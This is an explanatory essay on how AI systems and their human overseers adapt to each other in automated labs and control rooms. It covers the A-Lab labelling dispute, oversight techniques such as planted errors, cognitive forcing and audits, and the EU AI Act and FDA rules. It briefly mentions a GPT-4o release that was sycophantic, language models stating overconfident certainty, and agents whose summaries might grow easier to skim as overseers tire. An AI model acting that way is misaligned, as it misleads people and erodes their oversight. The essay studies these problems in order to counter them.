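*Adaptive AI decision interface for autonomous electronic material discovery* (Dai, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for scientists to change a search while it is running. The team, from Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago, used an automated laboratory called Polybot to improve a polymer that conducts both ions and electrons, a type of material useful for biosensors. Each trial was slow because the robots had to coat a film, build a transistor from it and measure how well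 it worked. The team scored each film by multiplying how easily charge moves through it by how much charge it can store per unit volume.

After each new result, an "AI advisor" checks whether the search is still making progress, retrains several prediction models to see which now works best, and estimates which settings matter most. Scientists can follow these findings on a live display and ignore them, or change the model or the range of settings at any time. They therefore intervene only occasionally, and the experiments continue if nobody does.

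The search covered 4,320 combinations of four settings, including temperature and coating speed. Polybot first tested 21 widely spread combinations, then used a Gaussian process with expected improvement to choose later ones. Results improved over the next 12 trials and then stalled. The adviser flagged the stall and recommended switching to a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. The scientists did so and narrowed the range of settings.

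About 20 trials later, Polybot reached its best result, 1,275 in the study's units. This was about 30% higher than anything it had found with the Gaussian process and two and a half times the value for a film made by the usual spin-coating method. The whole search took 64 trials.

Dai and colleagues also kept running the Gaussian process for comparison, and its results kept getting worse. This suggests that switching models helped, though it was only one search for one material. The software had already recommended the model the scientists chose, so the comparison doesn't show that human judgement helped. An automatic rule might have done just as well. The scientists may have contributed more by narrowing the settings, but both models ran after that, so the comparison can't measure its effect.

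The study covers both ways the model changed: it was retrained on new results, and people's decisions altered how it searched. It doesn't measure whether the scientists came to accept the adviser's suggestions more readily or could have spotted a stalled search without it. Dai and colleagues hope such systems will eventually imitate how scientists adapt while avoiding biases such as anchoring, but they did not test for those biases.

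### Feedback in ordinary language

Researchers talk to MIT's CRESt (Copilot for Real-world Experimental Scientists) in ordinary language. The system also draws on scientific papers, chemical compositions, microscope images and test results, according to MIT News' *AI system learns from many types of scientific information and runs experiments*.

CRESt first turns published information about each possible recipe into a long list of numbers. It reduces these to the few dimensions that account for most of the variation in performance, and runs Bayesian optimisation in that smaller space. After an experiment, a large language model combines the new data with the researchers' comments, and CRESt redefines the search space. A comment can therefore change which recipes the laboratory considers, as well as which one it tries next.

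In three months, CRESt explored more than 900 chemistries and ran 3,500 electrochemical tests. It found an eight-element fuel-cell catalyst that delivered 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. MIT News does not report how much the researchers' comments contributed to this result compared with the literature, the images and the number of tests.

CRESt also led the researchers to change how they worked. Its cameras could detect a misshapen sample or a pipette that had moved something out of place, and the system suggested causes and fixes. The team adopted some of these suggestions, and their results became more consistent, though people still did most of the debugging.

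With Polybot, anyone can see what a scientist changed by comparing the old and new temperature ranges. A comment to CRESt passes through a language model and then alters a search space made of abstract dimensions, so its effect is probably much harder to trace. If a chemist wrongly remarked that an element was useless, the system might stop exploring recipes that contain it, with no explicit ban on record.

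### The A-Lab dispute

A laboratory can also learn something false if its software misreads a result. The best-known dispute over this concerns the A-Lab's first major paper, published in November 2023. The paper originally reported that the laboratory had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days, figures repeated in the review *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials*.

The A-Lab's software proposed recipes learned from published syntheses, and robots mixed, heated and ground the powders. An instrument then scattered X-rays off each product. The angles and strengths of the scattered rays form a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. One program identified the crystals probably present, and another used Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a proposed mixture until its calculated pattern fits the measured one as closely as possible. If the target made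 up more than half of the product, the laboratory counted the synthesis as a success and moved on.

In *Challenges in high-throughput inorganic material prediction and autonomous synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues re-examined 43 claimed products, apparently the original 41 plus two that the A-Lab team had made later by changing the procedure by hand. They concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found that automated Rietveld refinement was not yet reliable and that the predictions had often ignored disorder.

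The databases that supplied the targets describe each compound as ordered, meaning each element has its own positions in the crystal. In a furnace, similar elements often share positions at random, and the result may be a material chemists already know. Leeman and colleagues judged that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds.

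About two years after the original paper, Szymanski and colleagues replied in an *Author Correction*. They wrote that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". After re-analysing the diffraction patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and called the other four inconclusive. They also removed one compound they had mistakenly included in the training data. The corrected total is 36 successes from 57 targets.

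The correction withdraws the claim of discovery, at least as most readers had understood it. The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as success. The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, so the software can be right in 36 cases even if most of those materials were already known. Szymanski and colleagues say that none of the 36 patterns fits satisfactorily without the target, though many of the samples also contained prominent by-products. The A-Lab therefore showed that it could make many of the compounds on its list, but not that they were new.

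Similar mistakes have occurred since. Juelsholt reports in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that a supposedly new compound designed with Microsoft's MatterGen, a generative AI model, was also a known disordered material and was in the model's training data.

### If these labels trained the next model

There is no evidence that anyone trained a new model on the disputed labels, but the A-Lab's design shows how a wrong label could spread. The laboratory keeps a database of the reactions it has observed (88 in this study) and uses it to skip experiments. If two sets of ingredients form the same intermediate products at a low temperature, the laboratory heats only one of them further, on the assumption that both will behave alike at higher temperatures. This can cut the number of experiments by up to 80%.

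The laboratory tried six sets of ingredients to make a compound of calcium, iron, phosphorus and oxygen. Five went through the same intermediates and were unsuccessful. The sixth produced peaks that matched no known material, so the laboratory treated it as a separate route, heated it further and reached a 75% yield of the target. If the software had mistaken those peaks for the familiar intermediates, the laboratory would have continued with only one of the six sets, most likely not the one that worked, and then recorded that it couldn't make the compound.

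A later model trained on that record would learn to avoid a recipe that works. As with the chemist's confident belief about recipe B, the laboratory would collect no data that could correct the mistake, so repeated retraining could converge on a stable but wrong model.

If a model learned from false successes, with 29 disordered products (two-thirds of 43) recorded as the ordered compounds it had predicted, it would become more confident in predictions that ignore disorder. It would then propose more targets based on such predictions, and the same software would probably confirm them.

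The error could also reach other laboratories through publications. The A-Lab's recipe models learned from 33,343 syntheses extracted from 24,304 papers, so about 40 mistaken entries would make little difference on average. They could matter much more for unusual compounds. The software starts from recipes for the most similar materials in its data, and the mistaken entries might be the closest matches.

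Another weakness was how Szymanski and colleagues trained the refinement program. They rewarded a closer fit between the calculated and measured patterns, using eight patterns from samples of a single compound. But a close fit is good evidence only if the right crystal is among the candidates. Retraining the program on its own output would improve the fit without adding missing crystals to the list of candidates.

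### More ideas than scientists can test

The A-Lab made its samples in 17 days, but the correction took about two years to appear. Checking is a bottleneck elsewhere in science too. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

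Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% also said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. Of those who saved time with AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter, or over an hour and 45 minutes for someone who saves seven hours.

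These are scientists' own estimates, and the survey recruited them through online panels that may have attracted frequent AI users. Codreanu and colleagues did not compare the respondents with similar scientists who lacked AI, so the survey can't show that AI caused the backlogs to grow. It is still plausible that AI did, because it makes hypotheses easier to produce, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that testing them in experiments is still slow and expensive.

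Scientists seem to be selective about what they check. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed greater expertise. They may also have checked answers outside the chat, which the messages would not show.

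Laboratories also face pressure to leave people out of decisions. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) cites a catalysis project in which human reasoning took 34.7 person-hours over 160 experiments, or about 13 minutes each. An AI agent needed about an hour of reasoning in total and ran experiments twice as fast. Thirteen minutes is not long to consider an odd result, but the time adds up when robots can run continuously.

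If scientists can't check every result, their choice of which to check will affect what the next model learns. This is an inference, since none of these studies followed checked and unchecked results into a model's training data. Suppose a laboratory's software labels 40 results as successes and 160 as failures, and 10% of the labels in each group are wrong. The scientists recheck all the successes because they hope to publish them, but have no time to recheck the failures. They remove 4 false successes, but 16 recipes that work stay in the data labeled as failures. The next model learns to avoid recipes like those 16, so the laboratory becomes less likely to test them again.

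Choosing which hypotheses to test could bias the data in the same way. If scientists test only the ideas that a model ranks highest, they will find out when it ranked an idea too high but rarely when it ranked one too low. If they prefer quick experiments, the model will learn most about questions that are easy to test.

Dai and colleagues avoided some of this when they chose films from the Polybot search for closer study. They used a statistical method to select ten films that covered the full range of results and settings. The films that stored less charge, which a study of only the best films would have left out, contained two crystal structures that the team believes nobody had seen together in this kind of material.

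## Designing the work and governing the updates

Dai and colleagues protected one link in the loop, the choice of which cases people examine closely, by choosing films from across the whole range of results. Other measures protect operators' attention, judgement and skill, or the records developers train on, or the release of new versions. Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty measures for people who oversee AI agents. Most come from research on automation, psychology and interface design, and a few are their own. They recommend using several together but don't test the measures.

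Researchers have tested planted errors, cognitive forcing and uncertainty displays on people. Rotation, scheduled unassisted work, audits of approvals and update notices are mostly still only proposals for work with AI, though some are long established in other fields.

### Fewer approvals and shorter stints

An operator who gets 300 permission requests a shift and has an hour to check them can spend 12 seconds on each. With only 30 requests, the operator has two minutes for each. Mitchell and colleagues suggest deciding in advance what an agent may do alone, letting software check anything that needs no judgement, and presenting related actions together as one finished piece of work. Claude Code's users rejected plans far more often than permission prompts, which may show the benefit of rarer, more informative requests.

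The drawback is that nobody sees the requests the filter lets through. Suppose 3 of the 300 requests are dangerous, and the 30 that reach the operator include 2 of them. Anthropic's paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, an operator who saw every request would stop about 0.4 of the 3 on average. With the filter, the operator would stop more than that by refusing just over 20% of the dangerous requests that reach them. A mediocre filter can therefore help if people were hardly reading the prompts, but not if they were reading them carefully.

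Rotation and enforced breaks deal with fatigue. But most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so rotation can't replace better prompts. Rotation also takes time. Bainbridge's plant operators might spend 15 to 30 minutes getting a feel for the process before taking over, which is 13% to 25% of a two-hour stint.

Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to remove output targets that discourage checking, and to keep people from approving work they benefit from. A small team may have to hire someone else to approve that work.

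### Planted errors

Airports have planted errors for more than twenty years. Threat image projection inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The software then tells the screener that the picture was a test, whether the screener reported it or missed it. Real bombs are so rare that supervisors could not otherwise measure how often screeners would find one.

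Planted errors may also make people better at finding real ones. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looking for a target among other objects missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. If 1% of an adviser's recommendations are wrong, adding 10 planted errors to every 100 recommendations would raise the share to 10%. If operators responded like the volunteers, they would miss about half as many real errors and would have 10% more recommendations to check. But operators may learn to recognise planted errors. Noticing that a steam cut is slightly too large is also very different from finding an object in an image, so the effect may not carry over.

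In work with AI agents, Anthropic planted dangerous commands as a test, but only once, to measure refusals, and not as a regular part of anyone's job. Mitchell and colleagues propose testing people regularly and giving those who miss an error a break, a rotation or retraining. They would also test the agent, for example by asking it to summarise a file they had deliberately deleted and checking whether it reports that the file is missing.

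The software must intercept a planted recommendation after the operator accepts it, so that it never reaches the steam valve. Engineers must also remove planted cases from the training log. The operator needs to learn promptly which errors were planted. Otherwise, if 20 are added to every 1,000 real recommendations, an adviser that is right 99% of the time would seem to be right only about 97% of the time.

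Operators may object more to the surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an employer could reuse such data to evaluate staff, and that people who know the measure may try to score well on it. An operator who could lose a bonus for missing a planted error has a reason to reject any advice that looks odd, even if it is good.

### Answering before seeing the advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forms of cognitive forcing with 199 participants, in which people had to answer before seeing the advice, wait for it or ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance more than simply explaining the advice did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

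Later results are less encouraging. Forcing did not help the physicians who worked with the failing heart-sound system. In a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) found that those who recorded an answer before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

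That pattern can make decisions worse. If there are two possible answers and the adviser is right with probability r, forcing raises accuracy only when

(1 − r) × fall in acceptance of wrong advice > r × fall in acceptance of correct advice.

Suppose forcing lowers acceptance of wrong advice by 20 percentage points and of correct advice by 3. With an adviser that is right 70% of the time, operators avoid 6 errors per 100 decisions but make 2.1 new ones. With an adviser that is right 90% of the time, they avoid 2 but make 2.7 new ones. Forcing is therefore most useful where the adviser is often wrong, or where following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting correct advice.

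Requiring people to record their own judgment first may also fail to catch errors when the AI gives no advice. *MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026) describes a hypothetical radiology department whose AI system detects 95% of lung nodules. The radiologist must record an independent assessment before seeing a flagged finding, but not when the system flags nothing, which the radiologist may take as reassurance. Karraz and Shahin conclude that forcing can't help in these cases, but this is true only if the requirement applies just to flagged scans. A department could require an assessment for every scan, or for a random sample that includes unflagged ones, though that would use up some of the time the AI was meant to save. Karraz and Shahin have not tested their hypothesis about how clinicians respond when the system flags nothing.

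### Displays of uncertainty

An AI adviser could instead show operators which recommendations to check. Moghaddam and Alipour cite work in which prediction sets improved people's decisions. A prediction set lists every answer that is still plausible, so a long list signals uncertainty.

Developers can set the length of the list with a method called conformal prediction. For example, they might take 99 past cases in which the correct action is known and note the probability the model gave that action in each. They then find the highest threshold that at least 90 of these probabilities reach. If it is 0.2, the model lists every action it gives a probability of 0.2 or more. The list will contain the correct action in at least 90% of new cases on average, provided the new cases resemble the old ones.

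Co-adaptation threatens that condition, because operators who follow the adviser change how the column runs. Developers would have to recalibrate the threshold regularly on cases with trustworthy answers. Even then, up to 10% of the lists could omit the correct action, and some of those would look certain because they are short.

Verbal statements of confidence are less dependable. Moghaddam and Alipour report that language models rarely express doubt unless prompted and are strongly overconfident when they state a confidence level, and that experiments link this to excessive reliance and more errors. They also report that explanations increase people's acceptance of advice more than they improve the joint result. Explanations reduced overreliance only when they made the advice easy to check. To meet that condition, the system could show the operator a pressure trend to compare with the instruments,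 instead of a fluent paragraph about why the steam cut is sensible.

### Regular unassisted work

Mitchell and colleagues propose that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI, either as an exercise or by moving between assisted and unassisted versions of the job. This is meant to preserve the skills that Bainbridge expected operators to lose. In simulators, periodically returning control to people restored their monitoring, but this is evidence about attention rather than skill. None of the studies described here compared practice schedules, so they can't show whether one unassisted shift a month is enough to maintain skill.

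Practising without AI on real cases can harm people if the AI gives good advice. At the detection rates in the randomised colonoscopy trial that Sánchez described, every 100 unassisted examinations would leave about 14 patients with undetected adenomas that AI would have helped to find. Doctors can avoid this harm by practising on recorded examinations, or by inspecting the bowel unaided first and then switching on the AI for a second look, although the second look makes the examination longer.

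Unassisted work also provides the baseline needed to tell whether skill is changing, but measuring a change takes many cases. Detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 30% to 25% would take about 1,250 unassisted examinations in each period, which is feasible for a large hospital but not for a single doctor. Testing doctors on a fixed set of recorded examinations, each with known growths, would give a more precise result from far fewer cases, though it would not test how well they handle the camera.

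### Better records for training

Singh and colleagues want clinicians' reasons for an override to determine what the model learns, but they consider ten extra seconds per recommendation intolerable. Asking about only a sample would take much less time. If a clinician receives 500 recommendations a week and overrides 50, asking about one override in five and ten random acceptances, at ten seconds each, would take a little over three minutes a week. The acceptances need to be included because a log of override reasons can't show who accepted advice for lack of time.

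Developers could also use unassisted test cases or planted errors to weight staff's judgements by competence, because they know the right answers independently. By contrast, the method that Singh and colleagues propose for estimating competence can favour the majority even when it is wrong. Nobody has tested combining these tests with competence weighting. Doing so would also turn a measure meant to support staff into a ranking that decides whose judgement the model learns from.

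Audits can show how often approvals are wrong. Suppose a team gives 10,000 approvals a month, 7,000 of them within five seconds. Auditors check random samples and find errors in 15% of the quick approvals and 5% of the slower ones, or 12% overall. Training only on the slower approvals would cut the share of wrong labels from 12% to 5%, but it would discard 70% of the data and overrepresent cases that made people hesitate. Developers could instead give quick approvals less weight, or use the audited items to correct for the errors. Auditing 200 approvals a month at 20 minutes each would take about 67 hours, and the sample would be large enough to estimate a 12% error rate to within about 4.5 percentage points.

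Mitchell and colleagues also propose a new check on the oversight loop, in which developers would track whether an agent's summaries become more confident or easier to skim as its overseers show more signs of fatigue. A correlation would not establish the cause, because tired people may ask for shorter summaries. Developers would also need to compare versions of the agent on the same tasks.

To compare cases with and without the model's influence, developers can hide its recommendations on a small random share of cases, if doing so is safe, and reserve those cases for testing. But this removes only the recommendations' immediate influence. Glickman and Sharot's participants carried a classifier's bias into answers they gave before seeing its output, so operators with a year of experience will bring habits they learned from the model to the hidden cases. Records from before deployment don't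 have this problem, but they become outdated.

### Testing and releasing updates

In a shadow test, the new version receives the same data as the live one, but operators don't see its advice. Engineers can then focus on the cases where the two versions disagree, because the update changes nothing in the rest. If the versions differ on 5% of 4,000 recommendations, experts have 200 cases to review. They may find that the new version is better overall but makes new errors where operators have stopped checking. Bansal and colleagues studied this kind of incompatible update.

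In a shadow test, nobody sees the new version's advice, so the test can't show how people will respond to it. An approval gate could include a second test, in which a few operators use both versions on recorded cases with planted errors. If they catch 70% of the errors with the old version and 50% with the new one, the new version's style may be discouraging them from checking its advice, even if it is more accurate. OpenAI's GPT-4o update shows why the choice of tests matters, since none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy.

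Operators also need notice of updates, so that they treat early errors as evidence about the new version and not as bad luck. A useful notice would name the kinds of cases where the advice has changed, with examples. Bansal and colleagues doubted that notice alone would be enough, and giving notice becomes impractical when a company can release 33 versions a week. Grouping changes into fewer releases gives people time to relearn where the system fails, but delays improvements.

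Engineers can restore the old model within minutes, but operators who have spent three months with the new one will experience the rollback as another update. Their responses to the faulty version also remain in the log. Each entry needs a version number so that engineers can find those responses and decide whether to train on them.

### Monitoring the loop

Each of the usual measures is ambiguous when used alone:

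| Measure | How to obtain it | What it can't show alone |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted baseline | Give operators some cases without the adviser | How well they use advice |
| Errors caught | Plant known errors | How many errors the adviser makes |
| Correct and wrong advice accepted | Compare responses with outcomes or expert review | Whether the advice changed the operator's mind |
| Override rate | Count overrides in the log | Why it changed |
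| Review time | Time the response | Whether the operator was thinking |

The baseline should include the adviser's performance alone as well as the operator's. Moghaddam and Alipour cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. A team can therefore do better than its operators would alone and still miss much of the benefit the adviser could provide.

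Mitchell and colleagues treat a falling override rate as a possible warning that operators are giving in to the system. They suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, and for reviews that don't take more time as the work becomes more complex. They also propose tracking whether people still ask for more information when the stakes rise. Any of these signs could accompany an improvement in the model, and experienced people may work faster.

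The override rate combines two kinds of rejection:

override rate = (1 − p) × share of correct advice rejected + p × share of wrong advice rejected,

where p is the share of advice that is wrong. A better model and a less attentive operator can produce exactly the same fall:

| | At the start | Better model | Less attentive operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice that is wrong | 10% | 4% | 10% |
| Correct advice rejected | 5% | 5% | 4% |
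| Wrong advice rejected | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Override rate | 11.5% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Wrong advice accepted, as a share of all advice | 3.0% | 1.2% | 6.0% |

The log shows the same override rate whether the model has improved or the operator has become inattentive, but five times as many errors get through in the second case. Planted errors can distinguish the two cases, because operators would still catch 70% of them if the model had improved but only 40% if they had become inattentive. About 40 planted errors before the change and 40 after would usually be enough to detect a difference that large.

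Both changes may happen together. If the model's error rate falls to 4% and operators reject only 40% of wrong advice, 2.4% of all advice is wrong and accepted, down from 3.0% at the start. The plant is safer even though its operators are less attentive, but it now depends more on the model staying accurate. To detect this, engineers need an independent estimate of the model's error rate as well as the planted errors. They should also base the planted errors on the current version's mistakes, since operators may still catch an old version's obvious errors while missing the new version's subtler ones.

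Incident reports are a poor substitute for these tests. Karraz and Shahin point out that when an AI system and then the radiologist miss a nodule, the record may show only the radiologist's error. Accept-or-reject measures also fit open-ended work badly, because a language model's answer can be partly correct, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. For a long program or report, reviewers would have to count the errors left in the final version.

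### The EU AI Act on oversight and feedback loops

The European Union's AI Act covers both how people change deployed models and how those models change people, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, providers (the companies that develop these systems) must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The organisations that use the systems are called deployers.

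The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it for problems, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider has considerable room to decide what is enough.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that awareness of a bias does not necessarily prevent it. They also argue that the Act divides responsibility badly, because the provider has to enable awareness but automation bias occurs at the deployer, where workload, incentives and staffing can contribute to it. Under Article 26(2), deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence. Enforcement will be difficult because a regulator often has to know what the right decision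 would have been to prove that someone relied on a system too much. Planted errors would supply that knowledge, but Article 14 doesn't mention them.

Article 15(4) addresses changes in the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, it applies to high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must remove or minimise the risk that "possibly biased outputs" influence the system's later inputs, and must counter any such feedback loops with suitable measures. This clearly covers a clinical model that keeps retraining on outcomes its own alerts have changed. It is less clear whether it covers an advisory model that engineers retrain once a year and release as a new version, or one whose confident style leads people to check its advice less. In the last case, the loop depends on a change in the operator's behaviour, which the paragraph on feedback loops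 does not mention.

In December 2026, neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, which had been due in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for the products in Annex I:

| Type of high-risk system | Articles 14 and 15 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as education and asylum | 2 December 2027 |
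| Products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before the relevant date come under these rules only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Whether retraining brings an older system under the rules may therefore depend on what counts as a significant change of design.

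Some control rooms may fall outside the rules or under different ones. The amended Act defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce danger, or one whose failure would endanger people or property. According to the regulation's explanatory text, a system meant only to assist users or optimise performance has no safety function. A company could describe the distillation adviser that way, though a bad steam cut might still be dangerous. For civil aviation, the EU must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules on AI safety components.

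The Omnibus also softened a general duty that already applies. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee a particular level. The technical standards that would make Article 14 more specific are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on automation bias, which would be one way to bring tested measures into the law.

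Article 14 does not require an unassisted baseline, practice without the system, or any measurement of how many errors overseers catch. While the Act was being written, the European Parliament warned in an opinion quoted by Laux and Ruschemeier that people working with AI miss chances to gain experience and refine their skills. That warning is not in the final text.

### The FDA's change control plans

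In the US, a manufacturer normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a significant change to an AI-enabled medical device. Since Congress changed the law in 2022, the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

The FDA's December 2024 guidance divides a plan into three parts. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a model that warns of sepsis might plan to retrain it every six months on data from new hospitals. The plan would specify the data, the test set, the performance the new version must reach, and how the manufacturer will inform users. If the new version fails the test, the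 manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a similar provision in Article 43(4). If a high-risk system continues to learn, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification and so do not require a new assessment.

Both procedures make engineers decide what an acceptable update is before they see the results, so they can't lower the standard to suit a disappointing version. But the procedures only govern changes to the model, and clinicians can change without any update. Suppose the sepsis model detects 90% of cases and doctors find half of those it misses, so 5% of all cases go undetected. A new version detects 93% and passes its test. If the doctors have come to rely on it and now find only a fifth of the cases it misses, 5.6% go undetected. The update would meet its performance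 target, but more patients with sepsis would go untreated. A manufacturer could add a test of doctors and model together to its plan, but the hospital would still have to find out how well its doctors perform after a year of using the system.
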